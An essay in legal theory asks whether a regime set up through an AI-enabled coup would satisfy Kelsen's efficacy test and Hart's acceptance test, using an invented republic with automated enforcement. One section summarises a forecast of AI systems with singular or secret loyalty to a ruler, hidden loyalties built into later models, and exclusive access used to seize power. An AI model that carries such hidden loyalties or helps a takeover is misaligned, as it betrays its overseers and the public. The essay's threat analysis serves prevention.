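# Whether an order enforced by AI systems meets legal tests of efficacy and acceptance

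## What is the legal question when someone seizes power with AI?

A coup d'état is an unlawful seizure of state power, usually by soldiers or members of the government itself. The legal scholar Tayyab Mahmud (1994), in *Jurisprudence of Successful Treason*, cites a count of 232 coups between 1945 and 1978, all but 11 of them in post-colonial societies. In the past, a coup needed the help, or at least the inaction, of many people. Some researchers expect that artificial intelligence could remove that need, so that a very small group, or even one person, could take over a state and run it with machines. The legal question is whether such a ruler's commands would be law. Legal theory has two well-known tests for this, one from the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen (1881–1973) and the other from the English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

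### Why a successful coup is a problem for courts

After a coup, judges still have to hear rent disputes and theft cases, and they must decide which law applies. Under the old constitution, the usurper has committed treason, his decrees have no legal force, and the officers who carry them out have no authority to do so. But that constitution may no longer govern anything. The legislature it set up no longer meets, and a judge who insists on applying it may find that nobody carries out her orders.

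Mahmud lists the questions that a seizure of power raises. Are the plotters guilty of treason, and can anyone try them for it? Does the constitutional order survive? If not, where does the new regime get its power to make law? These questions tend to reach judges through ordinary disputes, as they reached Pakistan's Supreme Court in 1958 through four criminal appeals.

The legal question is whether the new regime is valid, which is separate from whether it deserves support. Mahmud complains that courts have repeatedly conflated a regime's validity with its legitimacy, which he regards as a political and moral matter. Validity is the narrower concept, since a norm is valid if it belongs to the legal order, meaning all the norms in force in a territory and the institutions that make and apply them. A lawyer can therefore consistently accept that a decree is valid while thinking that the man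 who issued it is a criminal.

### Kelsen: a failed coup is treason, a successful one founds a legal order

In *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), Kelsen asks why putting a man in jail is a legal act. He answers that the jailing is lawful because a court ordered it. The court's order is valid because it applies a criminal statute, and the statute is valid because the legislature made it in the way the constitution prescribes. That constitution may owe its validity to an older one, but the chain eventually reaches a first constitution that no earlier law authorised. Kelsen notes that its maker may have been a usurper.

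Kelsen held that no fact could make that first constitution binding, because the fact that something happens never implies that anybody ought to do anything. A bandit may be able to enforce his demand for cash, but the demand binds no one. So lawyers who treat the first constitution as binding must presuppose that one ought to behave as it prescribes. Kelsen called this presupposition the basic norm. Nobody enacts it, and nobody is rationally required to adopt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law* explains that an anarchist can reject it and see only power relations where a lawyer sees law. But anyone who argues about what the law requires, including the anarchist, has to reason as if the basic norm held.

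In ordinary times, a norm stays valid until its legal order invalidates it through the order's own procedures. Kelsen calls this the principle of legitimacy, a term that implies no moral approval.

The principle no longer holds when there is a revolution, which Kelsen defines broadly as any change or replacement of the constitution that the constitution itself did not provide for. In *The Dynamic Aspect of Law*, an extract from the 1967 translation of his *Pure Theory of Law*, he adds that it makes no difference whether the change comes by force against the government or from the government's own members, or whether a mass movement or a small group brings it about. The definition sets no minimum number of participants, which will matter once machines can take their place.

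His example is a group that tries to overthrow a monarchy and set up a republic. If the people whose behaviour the new order regulates come to conform to it, by and large, jurists regard the republican order as valid and judge conduct as legal or illegal by its norms. They have then replaced one basic norm with another. If the attempt fails, the monarchy's constitution has remained the law throughout, and the plotters' acts are treason under it. The legal character of those acts therefore depends on how everybody else behaves afterwards, even if the plotters behave identically in both cases.

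In Kelsen's terms, the successful republic has efficacy (some translations say "effectiveness"). A constitution is efficacious if the norms created under it are "by and large applied and obeyed". Efficacy limits the principle of legitimacy. Lawful procedure decides which norms are valid only as long as the order as a whole is efficacious. When the order loses its efficacy, every norm in it loses its validity, including those nobody disputed.

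Kelsen holds that a revolution always replaces the entire legal order, even though usurpers generally annul only the constitution and a few politically important statutes. The law of contract reads the same the day after the coup as the day before, but for Kelsen it is new law with old content. The old statutes now owe their validity solely to the new constitution, which has adopted them expressly or tacitly, much as German law once adopted Roman law.

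It is tempting to read all this as a learned way of putting "might makes right". Kelsen worked hard to block that reading. Efficacy, he says, is a condition of validity and not the reason for it. A man must have been born in order to live, and he must eat in order to stay alive, yet life is neither birth nor food. Kelsen also sets the reasoning out as a syllogism:

- One ought to behave according to the constitution that is actually established and efficacious.
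- This constitution is actually established and efficacious.
- Therefore one ought to behave according to the legal order based on it.

The first premise is the basic norm, which lawyers presuppose. The second is a claim of fact, and it is the one a usurper can try to make true.

Critics doubt that Kelsen can give efficacy so limited a role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that once actual practice fixes the content of the basic norm, Kelsen has in effect explained validity by social facts, which he had set out to avoid. Mahmud makes the more practical objection that judges have often used Kelsen's theory of law as a rule for deciding cases. In Mahmud's survey of post-colonial common law countries, courts validated every usurper regime then in power except one.

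### Hart: citizens who obey and officials who accept

Hart rests a legal system on specific social facts. He first divides its rules into two layers. Primary rules tell people what they must and must not do. Secondary rules are about other rules, and Pomona College's *Primary and secondary rules* lists the three kinds Hart thought essential. The rule of recognition identifies which rules are law. Rules of change govern how people make and alter laws, and rules of adjudication govern how they settle conflicts over what the laws mean.

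Hart's rule of recognition plays roughly the same role as Kelsen's basic norm. In "The Foundations of a Legal System", the sixth chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart asks whether a by-law of Oxfordshire County Council is valid. It is valid because a ministerial order gave the council the power to make it. The order is valid because a statute empowered the minister, and the statute is valid because what the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. Questions about validity stop at this last rule. Kelsen would say that lawyers presuppose the rule's validity. Hart finds this misleading, rather like saying that we assume, but cannot prove, that the standard metre bar in Paris is correct. For Hart, the rule is neither valid nor invalid. It exists because courts, officials and private persons use it to identify the law, and an observer can check whether they do.

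From this Hart arrives at two minimum conditions, which he describes as both necessary and sufficient for the existence of a legal system:

1. People generally obey the rules of behaviour that are valid by the system's ultimate criteria.
2. Officials effectively accept the rule of recognition, and the rules of change and adjudication, as common public standards of official behaviour.

The two conditions set very different requirements for private citizens and officials. Citizens may obey from any motive, including fear and inertia, and need have no opinion about whether anyone else should obey. Officials must take what Hart calls the internal point of view, which means they treat the rule as a standard for themselves and their colleagues and criticise departures from it as lapses. Hart insists that this is more than a matter of good administration, because there would no longer be a single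 legal system if some judges treated Acts of Parliament as law each "for his part only" and did not criticise colleagues who ignored them.

Hart also makes a narrower claim than Kelsen about what a coup changes. A revolution always breaks some of the existing laws, but it may only put unauthorised people into existing offices and leave the constitution and the legal system in place. Hart doesn't fix an exact moment when an old legal system ends. Courts may keep applying its criteria, at home or in exile, even though their orders have no effect in the territory. As long as there is a considerable chance of restoration, nobody can say without qualification that the old system has ceased to exist. Hart mentions the White Russian who still claims property under the inheritance rules of Tsarist Russia, and considers such a claim usually futile but not meaningless. A week of control over the capital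 therefore proves very little, because the test is whether obedience and official acceptance become a settled practice.

### What AI would change

Kelsen and Hart could assume that a regime which got its norms applied had persuaded, bribed or frightened many people into applying them. AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (August 2025) describes how much persuasion this has taken. Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to present a military coup as a struggle over expectations. Soldiers do not want to shoot one another, and they want to be on the winning side. The plotters therefore capture the radio station, announce that the army supports them and count on nobody contradicting the claim. Davidson thinks a tenth of the forces might be enough if each of the others believes the rest have joined the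 coup.

The other main type, the executive coup, is slower. A head of state fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists until no checks on his power remain. Davidson's main example is Venezuela. In this type of coup too, the ruler needs helpers, and they need a justification they can accept. Those who seize power can still lose it afterwards. Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back because discontent was so widespread.

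Even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people may refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that sufficiently advanced AI would end this dependence. It describes human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as one of the crucial checks on power throughout history. If AI systems could do the work instead, a refusal would do the ruler little harm, and strikes and civil disobedience might achieve nothing. The ruler could eventually replace even the allies who had helped him take power.

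The report names three risk factors:

- **Singular loyalty.** Leaders could staff an institution with AI systems that obey one person or a small group. In one of the report's scenarios an army, under pressure from a rival power, buys robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody has settled which comes first when the two conflict.
- **Secret loyalty.** A system could appear to serve its institution while it works for someone else. The head of an AI company might have one generation of systems build the hidden loyalty into the next, until systems of this kind reach the armed forces.
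- **Exclusive access.** A few people might control abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking that nobody else can match. Unlike the other two, this one does not depend on the state having already handed its army or its ministries over to machines. The group could build a force of its own in secret.

This is a forecast, and its scenarios are invented. Forethought considers AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. It says that all three factors require capabilities much more advanced than those of April 2025, when the report came out, and acknowledges broad disagreement about whether and when AI will reach that level. The nearest thing to direct evidence concerns secret loyalty. Researchers have already trained demonstration models that hide their aims, but Forethought calls this sort of deception basic and easy to discover.

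Forethought is mainly concerned with preventing such a coup. The legal question is whether the resulting order would meet the older tests if prevention failed. The answer has to be inferred, because Kelsen and Hart framed those tests for states that people ran. In such states, efficacy was also indirect evidence of cooperation, since if the usurper's decrees were in force, somebody had been willing to make the arrests and sign the permits. Once machines do that work, widespread compliance no longer shows that anybody was willing to cooperate.

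### An invented republic

In a hypothetical case, the elected president of a republic annuls the constitution, dissolves the legislature and proclaims a new constitution that makes his decrees the highest law. He keeps most of the old statutes. AI systems loyal to him control the weapons, the payment networks and the public records. A year later, nearly everyone pays taxes to his treasury and obeys his curfew. By Kelsen's definition this is a revolution, even though it came from inside the government and perhaps without a shot being fired.

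Now take a shopkeeper who stays open after curfew, and three ways in which the president might have arranged his state.

In the first arrangement, machines enforce the law, but the judges are human. Cameras detect the open shop, and a computer system takes the fine from the owner's account without a human first deciding her case. If she contests the fine, the judge who hears her case cites the new constitution.

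The second arrangement has machine judges as well. An AI system hears her complaint and rules on it, and other machines carry out the ruling. Human ministers still have authority over them, write the regulations and direct the departments.

In the third arrangement, the president is the only human who still works for the state. Machines draft the curfew decree for him, detect the breach, decide the case and collect the fine.

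The shopkeeper may notice hardly any difference between the three arrangements, and the rate of compliance could be the same in all of them, but the difference may decide whether each meets the two tests. Kelsen requires norms that are by and large applied and obeyed. Here machines apply them, and many people have little choice but to obey, so it is unclear whether their compliance counts. Hart asks little about citizens' motives, but he also requires officials who accept the rule of recognition as a shared standard. Judges might do so in the first arrangement and ministers in the second. In the third there is only one man, and under the rule in question his word is law, which leaves open whether there is anyone whose acceptance counts.

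## Does compliance produced by automated enforcement count as efficacy?

Legal theorists disagree about which of three people in the invented republic help the president to establish an efficacious order. The shopkeeper likes the president no more than before, but she now closes at nine because she knows that a camera would record her open shop and a computer would deduct the fine from her account. The man next door has never heard of the curfew and has always closed at eight. A woman across the street stays open every night and pays the fine every morning.

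### Kelsen counts both obedience and sanctions

*The Efficacy Condition*, by the Oxford legal philosopher Thomas Adams, starts from a passage in the *Pure Theory of Law* where Kelsen describes two ways a norm can have efficacy. Legal organs may apply the norm by ordering a sanction in a particular case and carrying it out, or the people subject to the norm may obey it by acting so as to avoid the sanction. Kelsen uses "legal organ" for anyone who performs a function assigned by the legal order, such as a judge or a bailiff. If a machine can also be a legal organ, a woman who breaks a curfew and pays an automated fine every morning contributes to the curfew's efficacy, just as a shopkeeper who obeys it to avoid the fine does.

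By "by and large applied and obeyed", Kelsen can hardly have meant that a norm needs both at once, since a court has no reason to order a sanction until somebody disobeys. Burazin (2021), in *Efficacy as a Condition of Validity in Kelsen’s General Theory of Norms*, quotes a clearer version from Kelsen's posthumous 1979 book, where a norm is efficacious if people observe it and, where they do not, legal organs apply it.

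Kelsen eventually concluded that motives were irrelevant, a change Ramsauer (2025) traces in *The Efficacy Problem*. In 1925 Kelsen understood efficacy as a kind of psychological coercion, in which picturing the sanction moves people to act. He dropped the idea after reading the sociologist Eugen Ehrlich, who emphasised how often people behave lawfully for reasons unconnected with the law. By the time of *General Theory of Law and State*, Kelsen located the coercion in the content of the law, which provides for sanctions, rather than in the mind of the person facing them. In his posthumous book he wrote that "no attention is paid to the motive" when considering whether somebody has observed a norm.

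Adams reads Kelsen as counting people as obeying a law even when they act from fear of divine punishment. Ramsauer objects that, according to the same book, religion is then effective rather than the law. If a shopkeeper complies for fear of an automated fine, the law is effective on either reading, because the fine is the law's own sanction.

For Kelsen, efficacy is a condition of validity but not the reason for it, so even complete compliance would not by itself make the curfew binding. Better machines can help the president satisfy only the factual premise of Kelsen's syllogism, that the president's constitution is established and efficacious.

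The president does not have to succeed with every decree, either. The rule against theft remains valid when a thief escapes. A single norm that people permanently ignore and courts never apply can lapse through disuse, which Kelsen calls *desuetudo*, while the rest of the legal order remains valid. The president's legal order would therefore survive the failure of the curfew if nearly everything else in it remained effective.

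### Hart counts only obedience, and Harris only enforcement

Hart's condition concerns obedience alone. In *The Foundations of a Legal System* he takes the efficacy of a rule to mean that people obey it "more often than not", and he distinguishes neglect of one rule from a general disregard so complete and protracted that the system has never established itself or has ceased to exist. Adams points out that enforcement therefore does not count towards efficacy. Courts punish people only after they have disobeyed, so every fine is evidence of a failure. Hart accepts fear as a motive, so the shopkeeper's obedience counts towards the efficacy of the president's order, but the disobedience of the woman across the street counts against it, however promptly the computer collects her money.

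The man who closes at eight anyway is harder to classify. Adams reads Hart as holding that obedience requires knowledge of the law. On that reading, this man does not obey the curfew. Adams notes that Gerald Postema, another legal philosopher, interprets Hart differently.

J.W. Harris took the opposite position to Hart's. In *When and why does the Grundnorm Change?* (1971) (*Grundnorm* is German for "basic norm"), he discussed the coups and breakaway regimes that courts in Pakistan, Uganda and Southern Rhodesia had to deal with. Harris wanted to remove obedience from Kelsen's definition of efficacy and keep only enforcement. Adams objects that the main function of law is to control behaviour, so a legal system that achieves widespread submission has fulfilled that function even if its courts have little to do.

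Kelsen seems to have moved towards Harris's position late in life. On Burazin's reconstruction of Kelsen's posthumous book, a norm that most people observe still lacks efficacy if courts mostly fail to apply it to those who break it. The only exception is a norm that nobody breaks, since courts never have occasion to apply it. A regime with few supporters and reliable machines would do better under this standard than under Hart's.

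### Adams: enforcement counts, and so does the capacity for it

Adams defends Kelsen's either/or, with amendments. He applies it to the legal order as a whole and accepts that an order may control less territory than it claims. His test case is Yap, in Micronesia. Under American trusteeship, Yap had a legislature, a few judges and attorneys, and a legal code taken from the United States. Few ordinary people knew what the code contained, and most of the islands had no legal presence. The legal theorist Brian Tamanaha concluded that a legal system can exist without general obedience. Adams answers that the law did regulate the business of government and much of life in the capital, so a legal system existed there, with a smaller jurisdiction than it claimed. But he does not recognise a legal system that controls only its own officials, because it would be no different from a club. By this reasoning,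 a president whose machines carried out his rules among themselves while the population ignored them would have no legal order.

Adams distinguishes obeying the law from merely behaving as it requires. He adapts the story of King Canute, who commanded the tide to halt. If the tide had happened to turn at that moment, it would have matched the command without obeying it. For Adams, people obey a law if they would still comply without their other reasons for doing so, even if the law is not their actual motive. Most people refrain from killing for reasons unrelated to the criminal code, and he thinks it would be wrong to say that they do not obey the law. A shopkeeper who thinks the curfew sensible obeys it if she would also have closed had she thought it silly. Frederick Schauer, whom Adams criticises on this point, is stricter and counts people as obeying only when the law makes a difference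 to what they do.

Adams then argues that enforcement is an alternative to obedience. He compares two states in which most people break the law. In one the authorities can do nothing about it, and in the other they catch and punish the offenders. Hart would have to say that both legal systems had lost their force, which Adams finds implausible. Adams also cites the United States, which he says has the world's largest prison population per head and a legal system whose effectiveness nobody doubts. This example is weaker than the comparison, because Hart requires only general obedience, and a country can imprison many people while most of its population obeys most of the laws.

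Adams also amends Kelsen's requirement that legal organs actually order and execute a sanction. For Adams, the capacity to enforce is enough. Prosecutors often choose not to charge an offender, and people with a good claim often choose not to sue, but Adams counts non-enforcement against the system only when nobody is able to enforce the law.

The same amendment covers people like the man who closes at eight, who neither obeys nor disobeys the curfew. Adams counts him if the authorities could have enforced the curfew against him had he stayed open. The complete test requires that, for most laws in a system, people obey the law or the authorities enforce it or could enforce it.

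This test is easy for an automated regime to meet. If cameras cover every shopping street and the treasury can reach every account, the president may not have to fine anyone to meet it. But the capacity must be real, so a camera network that works only in the capital would support efficacy only there, much as American law on Yap did not reach the outer islands.

The test does not count a refusal to use legal powers as disobedience. Some laws give people powers, for instance to make contracts, rather than imposing duties. Nobody breaks such a law by leaving it unused, so Adams measures contract law by whether people keep the contracts they have made. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that the use of powers also mattered. He imagined a government that treats an ethnic group as second-class citizens and appoints some of its members to a semi-autonomous assembly, where they refuse in protest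 to pass any laws. He suggested that their refusal might harm the legal system as much as civil disobedience would. Adams replies that it does so only if it leads other people to disobey the laws already in force. A population that dared not break the president's rules could still decline to sue in his courts, register companies or sit on his councils. Raz, unlike Adams, would count such a boycott against the regime's efficacy.

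### What happens when enforcement becomes cheap

If enforcement is an alternative to obedience, a legal system could in principle exist almost entirely through enforcement, with almost nobody complying. Adams accepts this consequence but calls it far-fetched, although he remarks that some people in actual legal systems already experience parts of the law this way. He argues that the less a state can rely on its subjects' goodwill, the more it has to spend on imposing punishments and liabilities, and that it would usually find the expense unsustainable long before it reached pure enforcement.

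Adams does not discuss machines, but his account fairly clearly implies that a regime enforced by them could be efficacious, however few people went along with it. His concept of efficacy does not exclude a regime of pure enforcement, which only the expense makes unlikely. Machines would remove that obstacle if they could detect the open shop, decide the case and collect the fine for almost nothing.

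Some of the expense would remain. Taking money from an account is cheap, but prisons need buildings and food, and prisoners do little work. A president who had to lock up half the population would ruin the economy unless machines also did most of the work.

More importantly, cheap enforcement would probably prevent mass defiance. When a substantial fine follows every breach within minutes, most shopkeepers will close. Adams himself observes that states often secure obedience through the threat of enforcement. A president with cheap and reliable machines would therefore probably rule people who comply out of fear, and Hart counts such people as obedient. Pure enforcement would occur mostly where sanctions are too small to deter anyone, or where people are too desperate or angry to care. The president could then pass the part of Hart's test that concerns the population, as well as Kelsen's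 test.

### Waldron's occupying army

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Adams quotes, denies that enforcement alone would be law. An occupying army has its own organisation and chain of command, but Waldron doubts that these amount to a legal system for people who feel only "the sharp end of their bayonets". He holds that a legal system exists only if most of the population abide by its rules. In his view, law does not govern people who conform only as cats and dogs do, because leashes, muzzles and kicks force them into line.

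Adams replies that enforcement is a special kind of force. It responds to the breach of a rule that lawmakers addressed to the wrongdoer, and formal procedures determine whether it is the appropriate response. Soldiers, by contrast, can use bayonets for any purpose. An army can also enforce rules, as under martial law, but much of what it does to a population need not take that form. Adams does not suggest that enforcement leaves people better off, since a bayonet wound hurts just as much whether or not the victim broke a rule.

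His distinction helps to sort what the president's machines might do. When a system fines the shopkeeper a published amount for opening after a published hour, and she can contest the fine, it enforces law in Adams's sense. When it freezes the accounts of people a statistical model has marked as likely troublemakers, it merely uses force, because they have broken no rule. Punishment under the president's secret edicts is probably also mere force, since he has not addressed those rules to anyone. All three practices could use the same cameras and software and produce equally obedient behaviour.

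Adams's reply only partly answers the objection, because it shows that pure enforcement differs from military occupation but not that the difference is enough to make it law. Somebody who shares Waldron's intuition could say that the population is merely under a more orderly occupation. But the objection has little force in the more likely case, where people comply because they fear the machines. Unlike a dog on a leash, which does not know that there is a rule, the shopkeeper has read the edict, worked out what it requires and acted accordingly, so she follows the rule even if she detests it.

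### A thousand occasions

Suppose the curfew applies to 1,000 shopkeepers, once each. Of these, 400 close because they fear the fine and 200 because they agree with the curfew. Another 250 have never heard of it and close at their usual time. Machines physically stop 100 from trading. The remaining 50 break the curfew, and the system fines 45 of them and misses five.

| Theorist | What counts | Result |
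|---|---|---|
| Kelsen | Conformity from any motive, and sanctions carried out | 895 of 1,000 |
| Hart, if obedience requires knowledge of the law | Knowing obedience from any motive | 600 of 1,000 |
| Hart, if it does not | Conformity from any motive | 850 of 1,000 |
| Harris | Sanctions carried out | 45 of 50 breaches |
| Adams | Obedience, enforcement and the capacity to enforce | 895 to 900 of 1,000 |

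None of these figures includes the 100 people whom the machines stopped, because it is unclear whether someone who could not break a rule has obeyed it. Adams's total would include the five who went unpunished if the authorities could have fined them and chose not to, but not if the cameras failed to detect them.

The figures for Kelsen, Harris and Adams also assume that a machine's fine is an act of legal enforcement. Without that assumption, Kelsen is left with 850 and Harris with nothing. Adams's figure drops to 600, because his only basis for counting the 250 people who had never heard of the curfew was what the machines would have done to them.

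With these numbers the regime does fairly well by every standard, but the theorists disagree when the mix changes. Suppose 950 shopkeepers defy the curfew and the machines fine 940 of them, while the other 50 knowingly comply. Kelsen counts both compliance and punishment, so he reaches 990, while Hart counts only the 50 who comply. Harris would also be satisfied, since 940 of 950 breaches are fined. Now suppose that 950 knowingly comply, 50 do not, and the authorities punish only two. Kelsen's count is 952 and Hart's is 950, but the curfew fails Harris's test because only two of 50 breaches are punished. On Burazin's reconstruction, the late Kelsen would also say that this curfew lacked efficacy. Automated enforcement would protect a regime from failing for lack of sanctions, which is more of a danger for a popular government with hardly any police.

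Santos Campos (2016), in *An Inquiry into a Normative Concept of Legal Efficacy*, observes that there is no agreed threshold for how many occasions count as "by and large", although the question whether a legal system is in force needs a yes or a no. Harris criticised Kelsen for this vagueness. Adams accepts it, arguing that most distinctions in political philosophy, such as the one between legitimate and illegitimate government, are also vague. That argument may be enough for philosophical purposes, but a judge must still decide whether the threshold is met in the case before her.

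Counting compliance is difficult even without a threshold. Santos Campos lists several problems that Raz raised, including that any method of counting acts of compliance is arbitrary and that offences may not deserve equal weight. A closed shop could be counted once a night or once an hour, and a breach of the curfew may not deserve the same weight as a breach of the new constitution. A regime with cameras everywhere could produce very precise compliance figures, but they would still depend on these choices, and they would come from machines that the president controls.

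### What conformity shows if people do not know the law

Ramsauer argues that in many areas of law most people are in the position of the 250 shopkeepers who have never heard of the curfew. In his terms, conformity means doing what the law requires for any reason, even by accident. Compliance means doing it with knowledge of the law, from any motive. Obedience means doing it because the law requires it. By these definitions, the 400 frightened shopkeepers comply with the curfew but do not obey it, and the 250 only conform.

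Ramsauer collects surveys of what people know about the law, mostly from the United States, Britain and Australia between the 1970s and the 2010s. Employees in California and Missouri answered about 40 per cent of questions on unlawful dismissal correctly, and employees in New York about 25 per cent. More than 1,300 American schoolteachers correctly answered 41 per cent of questions about their students' rights and 39 per cent about their own. In Michigan, former jurors were right on 41 per cent of the legal issues in the cases they had heard, slightly more than the 35 per cent for people who had not served. In several studies, people tended to mistake their own moral judgement for the law.

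These surveys show that people know little of the law's detail, but someone who fails a test on employment law may still know that theft is a crime. Most people would also soon hear about a curfew with automatic fines. But Ramsauer also argues that people who do know the law usually conform for reasons other than the law. They pay their debts and look after their children because they think it right, or because it never occurs to them to do otherwise.

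Legal theorists generally assume that law works by guiding conduct, that a legal system exists only if it is efficacious, and that it is efficacious only if it influences what people do. If most people neither know the law nor act because of it, it is hard to see how ordinary legal systems could satisfy all three assumptions. Ramsauer calls this the efficacy problem. Conformity alone is not enough for efficacy. Ramsauer imagines an obscure religious code, shared by three people in Springfield, Illinois, that happens to prescribe much of what the people of Illinois already do. Nobody would call the code effective in Illinois, even though conformity to it would be widespread.

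The Springfield example suggests that any usurper who keeps the old statutes will have difficulty showing that his own order is effective. In the invented republic, people go on honouring contracts and refraining from murder after the coup. Kelsen treats the old statutes as new law with old content, so this behaviour conforms to the president's order, but it conforms equally well to the order he overthrew. It is therefore very weak evidence of which order is in force. Santos Campos thinks of efficacy as the dominance of one system of coercion over its competitors, and on that view the informative cases are those where the two orders require different things. Taxes paid to the president's treasury and shops closed under his curfew are much better evidence than a low murder rate. A new regime would also have most reason to concentrate its machines on these cases.

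Adams answers the problem of ignorance by making the capacity to enforce the test of efficacy. Ramsauer objects that this abandons the requirement that laws influence conduct, which Adams endorses elsewhere when he says that coincidence is not obedience. Under a capacity test, a system could be efficacious even if almost nobody knew its laws and the legislature had designed them to match what people were already doing. A president with detailed surveillance data would be well placed to have his machines draft rules around existing habits and then announce that nearly everybody was complying.

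Ramsauer also finds the test circular. Under the test, a legal system is efficacious if the authorities can enforce its norms, but having a mechanism that can realistically enforce norms already amounts to having an effective legal system. This objection is serious when people do the enforcing, because the capacity to enforce then consists largely of officials who are prepared to act on the law. It is less serious when machines do it, because an engineer could find out how many streets the cameras cover and how many accounts the treasury can debit without knowing whether the republic has a legal order at all. Adams would then avoid the circularity, but the capacity he was left with would simply be power, which Waldron's occupying army also has.

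Ramsauer considers two other solutions. Postema suggests that law guides people indirectly, through customs that they understand. Ramsauer replies that the customs, rather than the law, may then be guiding them. He finds more promise in a proposal by the legal philosopher Christoph Kletzer, who holds that law is effective when people generally use it to classify acts, above all acts of violence, as lawful or unlawful. Ramsauer's reservation is that people can hardly classify acts by rules they do not know. If Kletzer is right, the president could have every shop in the republic closed by nine and still lack an efficacious order, because efficacy would depend on whether people regarded the money his machines took as a fine or as theft.

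## Is an order still law if breaking it is impossible?

In the invented republic, 100 of the 1,000 shopkeepers never had to decide whether to obey the curfew, because their tills and doors locked at nine and they could sell nothing until morning. The president might well prefer this to fines, since it leaves him no offenders to punish. But control can also be too complete to count as law. Kelsen thought that a norm makes no sense unless events could differ from what it prescribes.

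### Kelsen's upper limit

In *The Dynamic Aspect of Law*, Kelsen sets both a lower and an upper limit on how effective a valid norm can be. Discussions of efficacy usually concentrate on the lower limit, where a norm loses its validity because people never obey it and courts never apply it. At the upper limit, it must still be possible for what actually happens to conflict with what the norm prescribes. If everybody knows beforehand that the prescribed event "must happen anyway" under a law of nature, Kelsen writes, the norm is meaningless and nobody would regard it as valid.

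A decree that dropped stones must fall would exceed this limit, as would one forbidding shopkeepers to be in two places at once. The limit follows from the distinction between what is and what ought to be, on which Kelsen builds his theory. A norm gives people a standard for judging conduct, and there is nothing to judge if the conduct can't fall short of that standard.

Kelsen's example is a law of nature, so it doesn't settle whether an order is still law when engineering, such as a locked till, makes breaking it impossible. But his general requirement, that behaviour must be able to conflict with the norm, would mean that a curfew enforced by perfect locks isn't law.

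### One speed limit, enforced in three ways

Many kinds of automated enforcement are far from making it impossible to break the law. Several road traffic examples in Klaus Günther's *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* (2026) show how these differ from enforcement that does make it impossible.

A motorist drives at 30 miles an hour through a 20-mile-an-hour zone beside a school and injures a child. A German criminal court then asks whether a reasonable person in his position would have recognised the duty to slow down and foreseen the harm. The motorist was able to break the speed limit, and the law deals with the breach afterwards.

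Günther points out that threatened penalties do not stop everyone, especially when people can work out that the police will probably not catch them. A camera that photographs every car leaves drivers little hope of avoiding detection. But they can still speed, and someone taking an injured friend to hospital may decide that the fine is worth paying.

A control module in a car holds it to the speed limit, however hard the driver presses the pedal. Günther borrows the term "impossibility structure" for devices like this one, which work independently of the driver's will.

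Günther uses "technical prevention" more loosely, to include cameras and concrete speed bumps. But a driver can cross a bump at full speed if he accepts the damage to his car. Kelsen's limit depends on whether a breach remains possible, so bumps and cameras belong in the same category as fines. People can also break a trading curfew enforced by automated fines, however reliable the machines are, as the woman who stays open every night shows.

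### Is a locked till like a law of nature?

For a shopkeeper whose till locks at a nine o'clock curfew, the order might as well be a physical limit, since she cannot sell after nine whether physics or software stops her. She also knows beforehand that the till will lock, so she does not have to decide whether to obey. She can plan around the curfew by ordering less bread, but that does not make it a norm, because she also plans around the sunset, which is not one.

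On the other hand, locks can fail, unlike gravity. A power cut, a hacker or a technician could open every till in the city. Most engineered obstacles today probably also prevent less than the law forbids. If the shopkeeper can sell cigarettes for cash at the back door, she can still break the curfew, so Kelsen's limit does not apply to it.

Another reply is that the president's decree changes what happens. Stones would fall anyway, but the tills lock only because he ordered it, and they would stay open if he repealed the curfew.

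This reply is right about the decree, but it doesn't show that the curfew is a rule for shopkeepers. The decree makes a practical difference to the engineer who programs the tills, because he can refuse, do the job badly or take a bribe to leave one shop open. As long as the lock holds, the shopkeeper has no norm that he can break. Technical prevention therefore shifts the norm from the people whose conduct the president wants to control to the people who run his machines. As long as such people exist, it differs from a law of nature, even if the shopkeeper can't tell the difference.

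### Günther on the freedom to deviate

Günther generalizes from the shopkeeper's position. He argues that people have to adopt a norm, which means understanding it and deciding to act on it, and that they must actually be free to do something else. He means that they must be able to break the law, not that they have a right to. A person threatened with a severe penalty still has this freedom, because she can choose the penalty, but she loses it if a machine does the required thing in her place.

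Günther cares about this freedom because he thinks responsibility depends on it. People can hold an offender to account only if they assume that he could understand the norm and bring himself to follow it. They can also demand reasons from lawmakers, and in a democracy the same person should be able to act as author of the law on one occasion and as its addressee on another. If machines produced all lawful behaviour, nobody would need these abilities, and Günther fears that people would lose them, along with the ability to criticise the law. He supports this psychological prediction with argument rather than data. Part of his argument also applies to the president's republic however the president enforces his decrees, because the people there have no say in making the law.

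More relevantly, he quotes the legal scholar Christina Mulligan, who warns that perfect enforcement would make it harder for a society to build momentum to change unjust laws. If many shopkeepers on a street defy the curfew and keep their lights on, everybody can see how unpopular it is, but doors that lock automatically at nine would hide that opposition.

But Günther makes a large concession. He asks why engineers shouldn't fit cars with a chip that slows them down automatically, or with a device that stops a drunk driver from starting the engine. He thinks it would be hard to argue publicly against the aims of such measures. He sees the issue as one of "degree or scope", as long as technology does not replace responsibility altogether. His definition of a norm seems to imply that the curfew isn't working as a norm for a shopkeeper behind a locked door, but his concession implies that a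 legal order can contain many such measures and still be a legal order.

### Fuller and Waldron on responsible agents

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that lawmakers who govern by rules commit themselves to treating each person as "a responsible agent, capable of understanding and following rules" (quoted in Waldron 2009, *Dignity and Rank*). In his view, anyone who judges people by unpublished or retrospective laws, or orders them to do the impossible, shows indifference to their powers of self-determination.

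When the president enforces a ban with a lock, he forbids something that nobody can do. As with an order to do the impossible, the person's decision makes no difference. Fuller's complaint about unpublished laws is also relevant. A shopkeeper who is fined can usually find out which rule she is supposed to have broken, but if her till stops working, she may not know whether the cause is a rule or a fault. The president could govern this way without publishing anything. If he published the rule and let her appeal to have the till unlocked, that would answer the complaint about secrecy, but she still couldn't choose whether to obey.

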